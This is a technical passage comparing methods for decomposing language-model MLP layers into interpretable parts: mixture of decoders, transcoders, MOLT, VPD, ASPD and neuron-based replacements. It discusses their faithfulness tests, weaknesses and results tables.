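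This is evidence that individual experts can change what the model writes in a consistent way. But a λ of 100 may be far above the coefficients that the gate normally assigns, so the test reveals little about an expert's ordinary influence. The same λ may also disturb the two designs by very different amounts, because the added vectors may differ in length. The judges looked only for a theme common to the ten texts and did not check whether it matched the text that normally activates the expert, so an expert that responds to months could pass by making the model write about football.

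Two other tests that researchers have used on transcoders are missing. One, used by Paulo and colleagues, scores units by how well a language model's descriptions of them predict when they are active.

The other is circuit analysis, which traces how units in one layer influence units in later layers. Dunefsky and colleagues could do this from the weights because each pair of transcoder units has one fixed connection strength. Between two MxD layers, the direct contribution of expert n to the gate score of a later expert m is

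aₙ Σ_h z_h (cₙ * d_h) · g_m,

where g_m is the later expert's column in its gate matrix. The weights fix the value of (cₙ * d_h) · g_m, but there is one such value for each hidden unit. In GPT-2, a single pair of experts therefore has 3,072 connection strengths, and their combined effect depends on all the values of z.

### An exact copy at K = 1

Chrysos argues that preserving the model's performance is crucial if the learned parts are to "truly emulate the base model's intricacies". Accuracy may be necessary for that, but it is not sufficient. An MxD could score perfectly on every accuracy test above at K = 1 by using the original layer's E and D and one always-active expert that leaves Dᵀz unchanged. In GPT-2, the other 21,489 experts would never be active. A transcoder of practical width cannot reproduce the layer this way, so a low error at small K is much weaker evidence of a successful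 decomposition for an MxD than for a transcoder.

The shared expert that trained MxDs develop resembles this case. It performs a common base transformation, and it emerges even though no term in the loss rewards it. Oldfield and colleagues concluded that this expert had not learned the original decoder. They measured the distance between the two matrices in a GPT-2 layer with K = 64, taking the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, and got 208.1. The MxD's base decoder D was 221.7 from the original decoder by the same measure.

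This rules out an entry-by-entry copy, but two layers can compute the same function with different matrices. For example, the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so swapping two columns of E and the corresponding two rows of D leaves every output unchanged. In the small example above, such a swap produces a D at distance 2 from the original. Since an MxD learns its encoder from scratch, there is no reason to expect its hidden units to appear in the original order. A more informative test would keep only the shared expert active and measure how well the layer still reproduces the original's outputs, but Oldfield and colleagues do not report one.

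Oldfield and colleagues see the shared expert as helpful because, if one expert handles what all tokens have in common, the other K − 1 can specialise in what is particular to each token. Developers of some recent mixture-of-experts models, including Llama 4, build in a shared expert for similar reasons. Oldfield and colleagues also compare it to the linear map of a skip transcoder, which likewise acts on every token. But that map is a fixed linear function of the input, while a shared expert in an MxD has access to a nonlinear encoder as wide as the original's, so it could in principle do everything the original layer does. The probing and steering results support the claim that other experts specialise, but they don't measure how much of the output those experts account for.

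Oldfield and colleagues also offer a way to avoid a shared expert. During training, they draw K at random from a range around its intended value (16 to 48 for K = 32). In two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, this largely removed the shared expert on an example prompt and left the reconstruction error about the same.

Removing the shared expert doesn't remove the possibility of a hidden copy, because several experts can carry it together. Write each expert's vector as cₙ = (1, …, 1) + δₙ, where δₙ is what distinguishes it from the others, and let s be the sum of the active coefficients. The output is then

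ŷ = s·Dᵀz + (Σₙ aₙδₙ) * (Dᵀz).

If s stays close to 1, the first term can be a complete copy of the original layer, whichever experts are active. Only the second term depends on which experts the gate picks. Training with a random K makes it harder to spread the copy evenly over all the active experts, because s would then change with K. But the few experts with the largest coefficients could still provide the copy. Measuring how much the vector Cᵀa varies from token to token would help show whether this happens. If it were nearly constant, the layer would be close to an ordinary dense MLP layer.

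Because of the hidden units, K also means something different for an MxD than for a transcoder. In GPT-2 with K = 32, a transcoder's output is a sum of 32 fixed directions, each multiplied by one number. An MxD's output depends on 32 coefficients and 3,072 hidden units, a total of 3,104 numbers, which is slightly more than the 3,072 in the original layer. The gate's choices are still as sparse as a transcoder's, and someone could still label an expert by the text that activates it. But to explain why the active experts produced a particular output, that person would also have to explain Dᵀz, which depends on hidden units that are as dense as those in the original layer.

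## How does MxD compare with other ways of decomposing a model?

The method most similar to MxD is the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it at about the same time and learned of MxD only when they published. Like MxD, MOLT replaces an MLP layer with many matrices, few of which are active on each token. Unlike MxD, it has no dense hidden units, so each matrix acts directly on the layer's input.

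### Low-rank transforms

A MOLT computes

ŷ = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

The vector eₜ and the threshold bₜ determine the coefficient of transform t. Vₜ reduces the input to r numbers and Uₜ expands them into an output, so the transform has rank at most r. A penalty in the training loss pushes most coefficients to zero. It multiplies each coefficient by the size of the transform's matrix, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficient and enlarging the matrix.

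Lindsey and colleagues wanted units larger than a transcoder's because they had seen transcoders break simple computations into very small pieces. One transcoder handled addition with a lookup table, in which single units stood for facts such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so a simple transformation can add them. If so, one matrix could replace many entries of the table.

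MOLTs gave the best results with a mix of ranks. For every transform of rank 512 there were two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank used a fifth of the transforms' parameters. The average rank is about 83, and each unit of rank needs as many parameters as one transcoder unit. A MOLT therefore has about one-eightieth as many transforms as a transcoder of the same size has units, whereas an MxD has almost as many experts as the transcoder has units.

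Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of matching sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For each fourfold increase in compute, they doubled both the parameters and the training steps. The largest transcoders had about ten million units and used 1,024 times the compute of the smallest MOLTs, but the smallest MOLTs still had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

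The result is striking, but the comparison controls only for the number of active units. An active MOLT transform can write to between 32 and 512 directions, while an active transcoder unit can write to only one, so some of the improvement must come from the larger units. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the largest transcoders may have stopped improving because of poor tuning.

### Testing the response to small changes

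Lindsey and colleagues tested mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely a replacement's computation matches the original's, by comparing how the two layers respond to small changes in the input. They described each layer's response with its Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. They wrote out the two Jacobians as lists of numbers, computed the cosine similarity between the lists (1 means they are proportional), and averaged the result over many tokens.

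The test can detect differences that reconstruction error misses, as in the earlier example of a layer that copies its three-dimensional input. For the input (3, 2, 0), the original layer and the transcoder with K = 2 both output (3, 2, 0), so the reconstruction error is zero. The original's Jacobian has three ones on its diagonal, but the transcoder's has only two, because a slight increase in the third input leaves its output unchanged. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

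The gap can be much larger in a realistic layer, because a transcoder's low rank also limits its Jacobian. If the original layer copied a 768-dimensional input, no transcoder with K = 32 could score above √(32/768), or about 0.20. Actual MLP layers respond more strongly in some directions than in others, which raises this limit.

On an 18-layer language model, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders with the same number of active units. Similarity also fell as the transcoders got larger, while it was more stable for MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet run this test on Haiku.

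Oldfield and colleagues don't include a Jacobian test in their main experiments. An MxD might do well on one, because its dense hidden units let the output respond in every direction. But an MxD that contained an exact copy of the original layer would score a perfect 1, so a high score would not show that it had split the computation into meaningful parts. A MOLT can't contain such a copy in one always-active transform, because a transform with a constant coefficient is a linear map of limited rank, and the original layer is nonlinear.

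### Separate transforms or a shared decoder

MOLT saves parameters by lowering the rank of its transforms, whereas MxD does so by sharing one decoder, D, among its experts. Two MOLT transforms can therefore depend on different parts of the input and affect different parts of the output, while MxD experts all rescale the same vector, Dᵀz.

The methods also differ in how easily someone can trace an input through an active unit. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the input as a sum of features, x = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂. Because a MOLT transform is linear, its output splits the same way:

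UₜVₜx = f₁UₜVₜs₁ + f₂UₜVₜs₂.

Each term is one feature's contribution. An MxD expert acts on φ(Eᵀx), and the nonlinearity φ generally prevents splitting the expert's output into one term per feature. Being able to make this split matters to Lindsey and colleagues because they want to use MOLT transforms in attribution graphs, rather than have people read the transforms on their own. These graphs show how features in one layer influenced features in another on a particular prompt. Each connection would be labeled with the transforms it passed through.

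Their first attempts had mixed results. The inputs that activated a transform were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder units. For example, one high-rank transform responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. It was harder to work out what the transforms did to their inputs. Some performed recognisable computations in attribution graphs, but many connections went through transforms that selected common words such as "is". In another case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the transform added little to what the features already explained.

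Lindsey and colleagues say they are "not yet confident" about the advantages of either design. They suspect that low rank encourages transforms to do narrower and more interpretable jobs, but neither they nor Oldfield and colleagues tested MOLT against MxD.

### Splitting the original weights

Transcoders, MOLTs and MxDs are new layers trained to imitate an original one, whereas parameter decomposition splits the original weights. Its first versions, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), worked mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to extend the approach to a small but complete language model.

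VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, or subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero.

A separate neural network then gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each token. An importance of 0 means that scaling the subcomponent down by any amount should leave the model's output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. Training tests these values by scaling down the unimportant subcomponents, both by random amounts and by amounts that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible. The loss penalises any resulting change in the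 output. Other loss terms favour decompositions in which few subcomponents are important on each token and each one is important only rarely.

The check covers combinations of subcomponents because removing all the unimportant ones together is too easy a test. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input, and the decomposition gives every training input its own subcomponent, which reads and writes along that input's direction. This decomposition is only a lookup table of the training data, but it passes the easier test. On (1, 0), for example, the matching subcomponent alone gives the right answer. If the subcomponent for (1, 1) stays on, it adds (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5). VPD's training penalises this error because it requires the output to stay correct whether an unimportant subcomponent is on or off.

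Bushnaq and colleagues also explain why the parts have to be simple. Without that requirement, the whole model could count as a single component, and a complete decomposition would split nothing. MxD's exact copy at K = 1 has the same problem. VPD avoids this by limiting every subcomponent to rank one, whereas MxD's experts are designed to be full rank.

### What VPD keeps and loses

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero, or between eight and nine per matrix. The cross-entropy loss depended on how they treated the other subcomponents. The last column below gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

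| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents add up to almost the original model. A readable explanation would use only the important ones, but with those alone the loss is 2.94, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents still matter collectively.

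Bushnaq and colleagues next replaced all four MLP layers and compared VPD with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can also write to later layers. VPD raised the loss less at equal sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per reconstructed MLP output, or active parameters. However, they had trained VPD on the model's final predictions and the transcoders on the outputs of single layers.

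Training the transcoders on final predictions as well eliminated VPD's general advantage. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when every layer received the original model's activations, as in training. But the same kind of transcoder raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions. The transcoders had evidently adapted to receiving the original model's activations, in addition to imitating the MLP layers.

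Oldfield and colleagues replaced only one layer at a time, so good results on single layers may not carry over to a model with several MxDs. Transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

VPD also seems less prone to splitting one mechanism into ever narrower parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual amount, VPD still used only 6,500 to 7,000 of them. Transcoders used nearly all their units at every size.

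VPD's main weakness showed up when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the optimiser more steps to find damaging combinations of changes to the subcomponents. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, even though the optimiser could change only subcomponents with an importance below 1, each within the range its importance allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an optimiser can add up tiny, irrelevant effects until they matter. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough, but they expect that VPD could have much more.

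VPD is also less practical than MxD as a replacement layer. The network that assigns causal importance takes the original model's activations from all layers as input, so the original model has to run before the network can determine which subcomponents to keep.

### Larger models and a wider definition

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to bring parameter decomposition to larger models. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the parts of a weight matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. It computes

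ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where the gate g_c is 1 if component c is active and 0 otherwise. The gates come from a sparse autoencoder that ASPD trains at the same time, which ties each component to one feature of the model's activations.

A transcoder is the special case in which the gate opens whenever v_c · x is large enough, so the same direction determines both when the component is active and what it reads from x. ASPD determines these separately, so an ASPD component is much like a rank-one MOLT transform with an on/off gate, except that it approximates a single weight matrix instead of a whole MLP layer.

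This definition of parameter decomposition is looser than VPD's. Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that the model withstand arbitrary ablations, because those requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. By VPD's stricter definition, a transcoder is not a parameter decomposition, and it is doubtful that ASPD is.

The comparison used one matrix from each of three models. A language model was given four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

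| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder version | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

ASPD's components were clearly easier to interpret than VPD's, but the transcoder version did about as well as ASPD on Qwen. The Qwen result covers a single attention matrix, so it doesn't show that ASPD can decompose the whole model or even one of its MLP layers. The main tests measure interpretability and editing, but not how well the model predicts text with the components in place.

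### Original neurons as a baseline

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on an assumption behind all these methods, that the original hidden units, or neurons, are a poor starting point. Averaged over four tasks, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of entries of the MLP's output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski built a sparse replacement layer from the MLP's neurons. They kept only the most active neurons on each token, computed the layer's output from those, and passed it through one extra trained matrix. On Gemma 3 4B, the replacement changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did but had substantially higher reconstruction error.

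When the researchers added a second matrix to MxD that maps the layer's input straight to its output, MxD's reconstruction error also fell below the transcoders'. The model's predictions did not improve, so the extra accuracy was in parts of the output that had little effect on them. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers trained the second matrix partly to preserve the model's predictions.

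Neurons also account for much of what transcoders learn. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder units that read and write along nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian similarity to the original was about 0.3. The neuron-like units alone reached the same score, while the other units together reached about 0.05. In a late layer of Gemma 3 27B, neuron-like units made up 37% of the transcoder's units and 83% of its activations.

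These results suggest that MxD's dense hidden units are less of an obstacle than they seem. If a few strongly active neurons account for most of an original layer's contribution to the predictions, the same might be true of an MxD's hidden units, and a few of them could then be enough to explain Dᵀz. But an MxD's hidden units may not behave like the original neurons.

Bushnaq et al. and Cao et al. used transcoders as baselines and did not test MxD. The table below therefore describes what each method counts and what researchers have tested, but does not rank the methods.

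| | MxD | Transcoder | MOLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Full-rank matrix with a shared decoder | One output direction | Separate matrix, rank 32 to 512 | Rank-one part of an original weight matrix |
| Counted as active | Experts the gate selects | Nonzero hidden units | Transforms with nonzero coefficients | Subcomponents with importance above zero |
| What stays dense | Hidden units z | Only the layer's input | The input that active transforms act on | The original model's activations |
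| Training target | Output of one MLP layer | Usually the output of one MLP layer | Output of one MLP layer | Final predictions, with weights that sum to the original |
| Faithfulness tested | Reconstruction error, loss, generated text | Reconstruction error, loss, Jacobian | Reconstruction error, Jacobian | Loss and predictions under random and adversarial ablation |
| Largest model | Llama-3.2-3B; one unfinished run on Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B, among models of known size | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | 67M parameters in full; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, with poor results |
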